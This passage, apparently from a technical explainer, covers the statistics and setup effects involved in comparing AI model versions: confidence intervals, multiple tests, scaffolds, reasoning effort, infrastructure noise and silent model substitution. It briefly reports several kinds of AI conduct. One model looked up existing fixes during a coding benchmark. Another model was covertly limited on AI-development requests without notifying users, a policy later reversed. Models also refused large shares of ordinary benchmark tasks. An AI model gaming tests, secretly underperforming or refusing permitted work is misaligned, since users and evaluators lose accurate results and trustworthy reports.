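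Averaging over enough runs can detect a difference that may not matter to anyone, such as one model solving each of 100 questions 61% of the time and another 60%. An average can also mislead people who can check answers and try again. In one of Wang's examples, model A solves each problem in 10% of attempts, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. B has the far higher average, but someone who can reliably check solutions can eventually get all of them from A.

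### Related items and short tests

The formulas so far assume that items are independent. Many tests break this assumption because they include several questions about one text or the same question in several languages. A model that misunderstands a text may get every question about it wrong. Miller brought the standard remedy, clustered standard errors, from the social sciences into language model testing. For every pair of items in the same cluster, the tester multiplies the two items' differences from the average score, divides the product by *n*², and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. If the model always gets the items in a cluster all right or all wrong, each cluster counts as a single item.

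Correcting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and for an Anthropic model the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

In the fictional test, tasks from the same software library could form clusters. If the 500 tasks came from 50 libraries with 10 tasks each, and the differences *d* within a library had a correlation of 0.1, the squared standard error would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The paired standard error would then rise from 2.0 to 2.8 points, which would cancel the benefit of pairing. Repeated runs of the same task also form a cluster, so ten runs of 500 tasks do not count as 5,000 independent tasks.

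The factor of 1.96 is also less reliable on short tests. It relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve, and the approximation is poor with few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many tests with known true scores and found that 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on smaller tests. The problem is clearest at scores near 0% or 100%. If a model solves 20 out of 20 tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%.

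For single scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all true scores as equally likely. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, both intervals have a lower limit of about 84%. For paired comparisons on short tests, they recommend a Bayesian calculation that accounts for the pairing.

The dispute over GPT-4 shows how much the number of items matters. GPT-4 gained 18 points on 50 programming problems with the formatting marks removed, but the unpaired 95% interval is about −1 to +37, so without the results for each item, the gain could be due to chance. It fell 33 points on 1,000 prime and composite numbers, a drop of about 17 unpaired standard errors, which rules out chance.

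### Uncertainty that more items do not remove

Adding items makes an interval narrower, but it may be narrowing around the wrong value. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, considers everything else a tester has to choose, such as the wording of the prompt and the model that acts as judge. In simplified form, the variance of an average score is

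item variance/*N* + prompt variance/*V* + judge variance/*M* + …

for *N* items, *V* prompts and *M* judges. With one prompt and one judge, the second and third terms stay the same however large *N* becomes.

Messing tested this with human votes and AI judgements on pairs of chatbot answers. The 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt were reasonably accurate with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 pairs they contained the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt only 78% of the time. In two other applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

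The size of the problem depends on the grader. In the safety test, differences between three AI judges accounted for 44% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for another 17%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, prompt wording accounted for less than 3% of the variance. A coding test graded by a test suite has no judge variance, but the choice of scaffold still affects the scores.

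Some published intervals omit even the data noise. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 agent tasks, bases its intervals on reruns of the same tasks. These intervals don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but when Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffolds, they overlapped for all 16. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5 system card that its method of resampling attempts "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Messing advises readers to treat intervals from reruns alone as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

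The right interval depends on whether the claim is about one scaffold or scaffolds in general. For a company that will use only the scaffold tested, the relevant interval is −1 to +7. On Terminal-Bench, the effect of a scaffold varied from model to model with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If this also held for the fictional coding test, the 3-point gain measured in one scaffold would have an interval from about −7.5 to +13.5 for scaffolds in general. Two versions from one developer may well respond to scaffolds more similarly than two unrelated models do, which would narrow this interval.

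### Many benchmarks at once

Developers usually announce a new version with results on many benchmarks. At the 5% significance level, each test of an unchanged model has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Across 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Half of the false alarms would look like declines, so the chance of at least one false decline is about 40%. Someone who picks one significant drop out of 20 results and reports only that drop has given very little evidence that the model got worse.

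The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each *p*-value has to be 0.25% or lower. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, but it makes real changes harder to find. In the fictional coding test, the required difference would rise from 4.0 to 6.2 points. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real changes. It compares the smallest of *m* *p*-values with 5%/*m*, the next smallest with 5%/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold.

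Two reanalyses from 2026 show how these corrections affect rankings. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 items from MMLU-Pro. The best and worst models were only 5.3 points apart. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly before correction and three afterwards, with either correction method. One of those three just missed the threshold under another reasonable statistical model.

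Mandujano Reyes also simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of simulations. Six independent tests would have produced at least one false alarm 26% of the time, but these tests shared models and items, so their false alarms tended to occur in the same simulations. The recommended procedure starts with a single test for any difference among the models, and compares pairs only if that test finds one.

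*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) compared nine well-known models' scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, including the 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs. Without the correction, each of the three would be significant at the 5% level in an unpaired test. A paired test was not possible because only average scores were public. Chandrahas therefore treats three as an upper limit, since a paired test on the results for each question might find some of these gaps significant.

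Looking at benchmarks one by one can also hide a decline. If a new version scores 0.7 standard errors lower on each of 20 independent benchmarks, none of the drops is significant by itself. Wang suggests adding up the differences, each measured in standard errors, and dividing by the square root of the number of benchmarks. Here that gives (20 × −0.7) / √20 ≈ −3.1, which is strong evidence of an overall decline. Kübler and colleagues also combine results from several benchmarks into one decision.

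### Repeated looks

Testing the same product repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tracker runs an independent test at the 5% level every day, as people have done for Claude Code, it has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm within 30 days even if the product hasn't changed. A tester who adds each day's data to the total and stops as soon as the result becomes significant also has more than a 5% chance of a false alarm.

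Daily trackers often compare every new result with one baseline. If the baseline is 3 points too high by chance, every later day will look about 3 points worse, and a month of low scores will seem to confirm a decline that never happened. Running the baseline many times reduces this risk.

A tracker can set a stricter threshold for each day or use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that have a 95% probability of all containing the true value, however often someone checks the results and whenever they stop. Each interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using confidence sequences to monitor agents and reporting a set of possible ranks for each agent when the data don't support a single order.

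### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no regression"

If the new version in the fictional test had instead solved 15 fewer tasks, the *p*-value would again be about 0.14, and the developer could truthfully report no significant decline. But the interval would run from −7 to +1 points, so the data would be compatible with a loss of 7 points. A smaller test would be even less likely to show a significant decline, which would give the developer an incentive to test less.

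To show that nothing important changed, a tester must first set an equivalence bound, the limit within which a difference counts as no meaningful change. The usual procedure, called two one-sided tests, assumes that the true difference is at least as large as the bound and looks for evidence against this in both directions. At the 5% level, it shows equivalence when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the bound in both directions. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the paired form of this procedure, which matches results on the same piece of text.

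In the original example, where the new version gained 3 points, the 90% interval runs from −0.4 to +6.4. With a bound of 5 points, the tester can't call the versions equivalent, because the gain might be larger than that. Someone who cares only about regressions needs just the lower limit. If the tester had decided beforehand that a loss of up to 1 point was acceptable, they could rule out a larger loss on such tasks, even though the same data don't prove an improvement.

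Evaluators should explain why they chose a particular bound. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points to test whether eight high-scoring models were equivalent, because the gap between these models and another group was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for bounds of 3 and 7 points. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle test in English and Korean, used 10 points. Four models differed significantly between the languages on McNemar's test, but by at most 4.8 points, which is within the bound. For a company deciding whether to install an update, 10 points would usually be too wide, since a fall from 73% to 64% could count as no change.

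Testers also have to set the bound before they see the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes a bound set in advance from one calculated afterwards, which shows only how large an effect the data exclude. In the fictional test, a tester who had set no bound could still report that the data exclude a loss of more than about 0.4 points, but shouldn't claim that the new version passed a test.

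### How small a change a test can find

Before running a test, a tester can calculate its minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference the test would detect with a given probability, usually 80%. At the 5% significance level, this is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to do so in 80% of cases). For the fictional test with one run, it is 5.7 points. If the new version really were 3 points better, the test would detect this only about 31% of the time, so an inconclusive result would be the most likely outcome.

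Miller rearranges the formula to find how many items a test needs. With plausible values and no prediction noise, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 independent items. On a test of 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond, ten runs instead of one would reduce the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Rare behaviours need a separate calculation because a test may contain very few instances of them.

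Showing equivalence is at least as demanding. If two versions are truly equal, a tester has an 80% chance of proving it only when the bound is at least 2.9 standard errors. With the noise levels of the fictional test, one scaffold and independent tasks, the limits would be:

| Design | Standard error | Minimum detectable difference | Smallest practical equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, one run | 2.0 points | 5.7 points | 6.0 points |
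| 500 tasks, ten runs | 1.1 points | 3.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 2,000 tasks, one run | 1.0 points | 2.9 points | 3.0 points |
| 2,000 tasks, ten runs | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |

To show that an update changed the score by less than 1 point in either direction, a developer would need about 18,000 such tasks with one run each, or about 5,000 with ten runs each.

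## Prompts, scaffolds and reasoning settings

The calculations in the previous section assumed that both versions ran under the same conditions. But testers often compare a new score with an older one that used a different prompt, scaffold or reasoning effort. Changing any of these can move a model's score by more than the gap between two versions, even with the same weights.

### Prompts and temperatures

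The wording of the prompt usually matters little on a simple test with a modern reasoning model. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. On 198 questions, the difference between two single-run scores near 77% has a standard error of about 4.2 points if the runs are treated as independent. A 6-point gap could therefore be due to chance, but a test this small could also miss a real effect of several points.

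Testing software can change the prompt between versions without the tester noticing. OpenAI's simple-evals package gives models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 a one-line system message (instructions placed before the question) and gives reasoning models none. Someone who uses it to compare GPT-4.1 with o3 therefore changes the prompt as well as the model. Packages also differ in their default temperature, which ranges from 0 to 1 across the four that Epoch AI examined.

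Prompts had more influence on older models, and they still have a large influence on agents.

### Scaffolds in coding tests

Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A typical switch matters less, but these maximum differences are well above the noise between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on the same benchmark and found that a model's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

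*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), shows that a scaffold can help some versions more than others, which can distort a comparison between them. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. CAIS ran every model in Terminus-2, a plain scaffold that offers only a command line, and also ran some OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product.

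| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |

Switching from Codex to the plain Terminus-2 scaffold lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 4 points and the older GPT-5's by 25. The measured gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is therefore about 21 points larger in Terminus-2 than in Codex. Both measurements are correct. Much of the improvement was apparently in working without specialised tools, which matters little to someone who only uses Codex.

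The choice of scaffold can also reverse a ranking. In the developers' figures, GPT-5.4 beats Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points, but in Terminus-2 it trails by 6.2. The gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 1.8 points in Anthropic's figures and 5.3 in Terminus-2, though with 731 tasks, the difference between those two gains could be due to chance.

### ARC-AGI-3 with and without memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means the model completed every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score of a leading model was 0.51% when the test launched in March 2026.

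In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI reran the test with its own software and turned on two settings. One retains the reasoning between steps, and the other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long session instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

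OpenAI argued that benchmarks always measure the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways. In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other scaffold, the "provider adapter", preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, with total costs rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

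| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

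The opening summary of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% score. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from a different scaffold, so the difference between the two scores reflects a change of scaffold as well as a change of model. In the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between the two models, a gain that the adapter cannot explain. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the harness's effect.

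The same split appears in the results for models released in October and November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude's other score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
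| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads with the standard scaffold, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. ARC Prize's results page lists ARC-AGI-3 scores in a single column without labeling the scaffold. It shows Gemini 4 Argon's adapter score but GPT-5.6's standard score, so part of the jump between them comes from the change in setup. Fable 5.2's 97.7% is almost certainly an adapter score too, since it is far above the model's standard score.

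The adapter is also poorly suited to comparing the newest versions, because scores with it were already near the maximum. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the best score rose by 7.6 points in the standard scaffold but by only 0.1 points with the adapter.

### Reasoning effort

For GPT-6 Astra, the effect of reasoning effort depended on the scaffold. Raising the effort from low to max added 45 points in the standard scaffold but less than one point with the adapter. In the standard scaffold, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. The run at max effort was the cheapest in both scaffolds, probably because a model that plans better finishes a game in fewer moves.

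The reasoning effort setting can change which model ranks first. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's overall index only at max effort. At xhigh, one level lower, it ties with its rivals at 62. Mowshowitz adds that in most of OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2, the OpenAI and Anthropic models have similar top scores, but OpenAI's models reach any given score at a much lower price. A new version can therefore be an improvement for its users because it is cheaper to run, even if it doesn't score higher.

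A single score at one effort level cannot show that kind of improvement. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost and connects the points for one model at different effort levels. With two such curves, a reader can compare versions at the same cost or the same score, and see whether one is better at every cost or only at high costs.

### Limits on tokens, time and machines

Every test limits how many tokens a model can generate. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model (120 billion weights) needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA-Diamond properly, and some companies that host the model allow fewer. If a newer version thinks for longer, a limit that never affected the old one can cut off the new one before it answers. The tester then records a wrong answer and may conclude that the model got worse at science.

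Time limits have a similar effect and also make the score depend on how fast the servers respond. CAIS allowed 100 minutes per task, with 8 processors and 16 GB of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* mentions that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though Anthropic did not measure this.

Anthropic measured the effect of computing resources by running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same scaffold and tasks. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The strictest setting gave each task exactly that amount and stopped it as soon as it used more, while the most generous setting had no upper limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a limit than in the strictest setting (*p* < 0.01).

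Raising the resources to about three times the recommended amount cut the share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure from 5.8% to 2.1%. The success rate did not change significantly, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. With even more resources, infrastructure failures fell by another 1.6 percentage points. The success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points because the model could use methods that need a lot of memory.

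In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. On a machine with little memory, the installation crashes before they write any code. Other models do the mathematics with Python's standard library and succeed. If an update only switched a model from using the standard library to installing the packages first, the model would seem to have lost ability when tested with little memory, but would seem unchanged when tested with plenty.

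The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic advises readers to doubt differences of less than 3 points on leaderboards for coding agents until they know the setups matched. This advice is most relevant to comparing scores from different organisations, or scores that one organisation produced a year apart. When a tester runs both versions on the same machines, most of the effect cancels out, unless the versions work in ways that need different resources.

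What an agent can access affects its score even more than how much memory it has. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro at max effort. When Cursor blocked most internet access and hid the code's history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the gap between the two grew from 12 to 19 points. Opus 4.8 had looked up the answers to about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points, which suggests it could solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking them up.

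### Splitting a gain between model and scaffold

Developers often release a new model together with a new version of the software around it. Suppose one announces that its coding agent has improved from 60% to 74%. To find out how much of that comes from the model, a tester also has to run the two combinations that the developer left out:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 66% |
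| New model | 65% | 74% |

With the old scaffold, the new model adds 5 points. With the old model, the new scaffold adds 6. If the two effects simply added up, the new model in the new scaffold would score 71%. It scores 74%, and the extra 3 points are the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both changes come together:

interaction = 74 − 66 − 65 + 60 = 3

The headline gain of 14 points is the sum of 5 from the model, 6 from the scaffold and 3 from the interaction between them. An interaction can arise when, for example, the new scaffold offers a tool that only the new model uses well.

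The interaction can't be credited to either change alone. The new model adds 5 points in the old scaffold and 8 in the new one, while the new scaffold adds 6 points with the old model and 9 with the new one. A tester can average the two values for each change, which gives 6.5 points for the model and 7.5 for the scaffold. These averages add up to the total gain of 14, but no user would see either of them, so reporting the separate values is more informative.

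An interaction is also hard to measure, because it is a difference between two differences. If each paired comparison has a standard error of 2.0 points, as in the fictional coding test, and the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 2.8 points and a 95% interval from about −2.5 to +8.5. The tester would need more runs or more tasks before claiming that the new model and the new scaffold work especially well together.

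ARC-AGI-3 scores allow a rough version of this calculation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard scaffold. If OpenAI's two settings tripled that score, it would be about 23%. GPT-6 Astra at max effort scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 98.6% with the adapter. Of the gain of about 91 points, about 55 come from the model, 16 from the scaffold and 20 from the interaction between them. This treats OpenAI's two settings as equivalent to ARC Prize's adapter, so only the general proportions are meaningful. They suggest that GPT-6 Astra gained much more from keeping its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

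### Three policies for choosing a setup

Testers follow one of three policies when they compare versions. In the two-by-two example, each gives a different answer or answers a different question:

| Policy | Scores compared | Gain | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed setup (old scaffold) | 60% and 65% | 5 points | Changing only the model raises the score in this scaffold |
| One fixed setup (new scaffold) | 66% and 74% | 8 points | The same, in the other scaffold |
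| Best setup for each version | 66% and 74% | 8 points | The new model can do more |
| Product as shipped | 60% and 74% | 14 points | Users of the product get better results |

Testing both versions in the same fixed setup changes only the model, so it is the right choice for attributing a difference to the weights. Other testers can also repeat it easily. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually sufficient for comparing models. ARC Prize keeps its standard scaffold partly because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But no setup is neutral. Progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 looked much larger in Terminus-2 than in Codex, and a scaffold that discards reasoning disadvantages models that depend on it. Running both versions in two quite different fixed setups shows how much the result depends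 on the setup.

Testing each version with its best setup suits claims about capability. But nobody can be sure they have found the best setup, so each score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. The comparison is fair only if the tester puts as much work into the old version's setup as into the new one's. Epoch AI warns that adapting the scaffold to each model risks tuning it to the test. Testers can reduce this risk by adjusting the setup on one set of items and measuring on another.

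With a scaffold that Zeng and colleagues built, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. The scaffold has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. Part of the gain came from reruns. The team replayed, at higher effort, every game with a score below 80 and kept the better result. An older model would need the same scaffold and reruns before anyone could say how much newer models have improved.

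Testing the product as shipped, with its default prompt, tools and reasoning effort, shows whether users will get better results after an update, which is what most of them want to know. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra with an updated version of Codex completed tasks on Mind2Web, a test of using websites, 1.9 times as fast as the existing product with GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is useful to Codex users, but it doesn't show how much faster the model itself is. A product can also change while the model's weights stay the same, as when Anthropic changed the default reasoning effort in Claude Code.

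The result does not apply to customers who run the model in their own software. In the two-by-two example, a company that keeps its old scaffold and replaces only the model gains 5 points, although the developer truthfully advertised a gain of 14.

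## Changes behind an unchanged model name

A provider can keep a model's name the same while changing its weights, the hardware it runs on, its numerical precision, the code that samples each token or the rules that route requests. A tester can therefore hold the prompt, scaffold and reasoning effort constant and still get answers from a different system than last month's.

Companies can also put different weights behind the same model name. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI pointed the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 at a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The system prompt, a set of hidden instructions given to the model, can change too. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on X three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other.

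### Three bugs in Claude in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse, and their complaints were justified. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the company's servers, and states that Anthropic never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded.

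| Bug | Models affected | Start | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Faulty token selection | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The routing bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. At first, the bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect many people. At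 0.8%, someone who sends 50 independently routed requests has a 33% chance of having at least one go to a wrong server.

The corrupted output came from a configuration error on Google's TPU chips, one of three kinds of chip that run Claude. An optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Users who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

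The faulty token selection had a history going back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token was sometimes dropped at temperature 0. Before drawing the next token, Anthropic's servers find the most likely candidates, whose probabilities are spread over several chips, and discard the rest. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits, so different steps ranked different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround.

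In August 2025 Anthropic fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a different bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the outcome also depended on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and warned that this might slightly change which tokens remain candidates.

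### Why the complaints looked random

Each bug affected different models and platforms at different rates, so two people using the same model on the same day could get answers of very different quality. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the routing bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while most noticed nothing. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to what seemed an ordinary load-balancing change.

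Anthropic's own evaluations did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations".

The routing bug was hard to see in an average score. If each task takes one request, the average falls by the share of requests affected times the average loss on each. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the score would have dropped by at most 0.8 points, even if all of those requests had failed. The fictional coding test, with 500 tasks and one run, reliably detects only differences of 5.7 points or more. With 16% misrouted, those requests would have had to score about 36 points worse to lower the average that much. A user whose requests kept going to the wrong server would have had the full loss on every request.

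Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working servers from broken ones, and it said it would continuously run quality tests on the systems that serve customers.

### The same open model at different providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can host the model under its name. Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, through different providers and kept everything else the same. Average scores over four runs differed between providers for every model. The errors it found included:

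- Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, especially for the model GLM-4.6.
- Some returned empty answers, or cut answers off before they reached the token limit.
- Some had a lower token limit than they advertised.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The model gpt-oss therefore performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

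Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and scored any that still failed as wrong answers, so the score gaps reflect both bad answers and missing ones. On its public benchmark pages, it normally resolves such errors before reporting a score. Testers who don't resolve them may mistake an overloaded server for a weak model.

Providers served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. According to Epoch AI, new releases often have bugs that people fix over time. A model tested in its first week can therefore seem to improve later even though its weights stay the same. The programming interface can also affect scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-percentage-point difference on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test, between its own interface and the standard one most testers use.

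### Which model answered for Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that screened each request for risky topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI development. Anthropic's own products, including Claude Code, sent flagged requests to the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Customers who used the model from other software through the API got a refusal unless they had set up a retry on Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

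Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of the tasks in its overall index, so the index score of 64.9 combines results from two models. Anthropic had stated that the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Both figures can be right, since benchmarks contain more hard science questions than everyday use does.

Separating a model's own results from those of its fallback model is possible but awkward. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. On the tasks that switched to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The classifiers selected those tasks by subject, so the gap between 22.8% and 17.6% reflects differences in the tasks as well as the models.

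Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing advanced AI models without notifying the user. Testers at first had no log of these cases to search, so a poor result on a machine-learning task could have come from a lack of ability or from a deliberate restriction. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage" and that it reversed the policy within about a day. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes a statement in which Anthropic explained that it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and ship them faster, but called the choice "the wrong tradeoff".

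API responses now name the model that produced them, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. If a customer has turned on automatic retries and a conversation falls back to another model, later turns can go straight to that model for about an hour, without the marker that usually shows a switch. Testers therefore have to check the model name on every response.

The screening of requests can change even when the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists an update to the biology classifier on 6 August 2026. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, and flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

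These substitutions complicate comparisons between versions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reports a score of 80.52% for that model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, with Opus 4.8 answering what the model refused. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.02% for the next version, with both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as substitutes, so a stronger substitute may have contributed to the gain. If Vals AI counts every task where a substitute helped as a failure, Fable 5.1 scores 79.03%. Substitutes helped with 23 of the 267 tasks, and the drop in score implies that 16 of those had counted as solved.

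The scaffold also affects how often the model refuses. LatchBio, a biology software company, ran one of its benchmarks on Fable 5.1 and found that the model refused 49.3% of the time in a scaffold called Pi, but 16.8% of the time in Claude Code.

### Why answers vary at temperature 0

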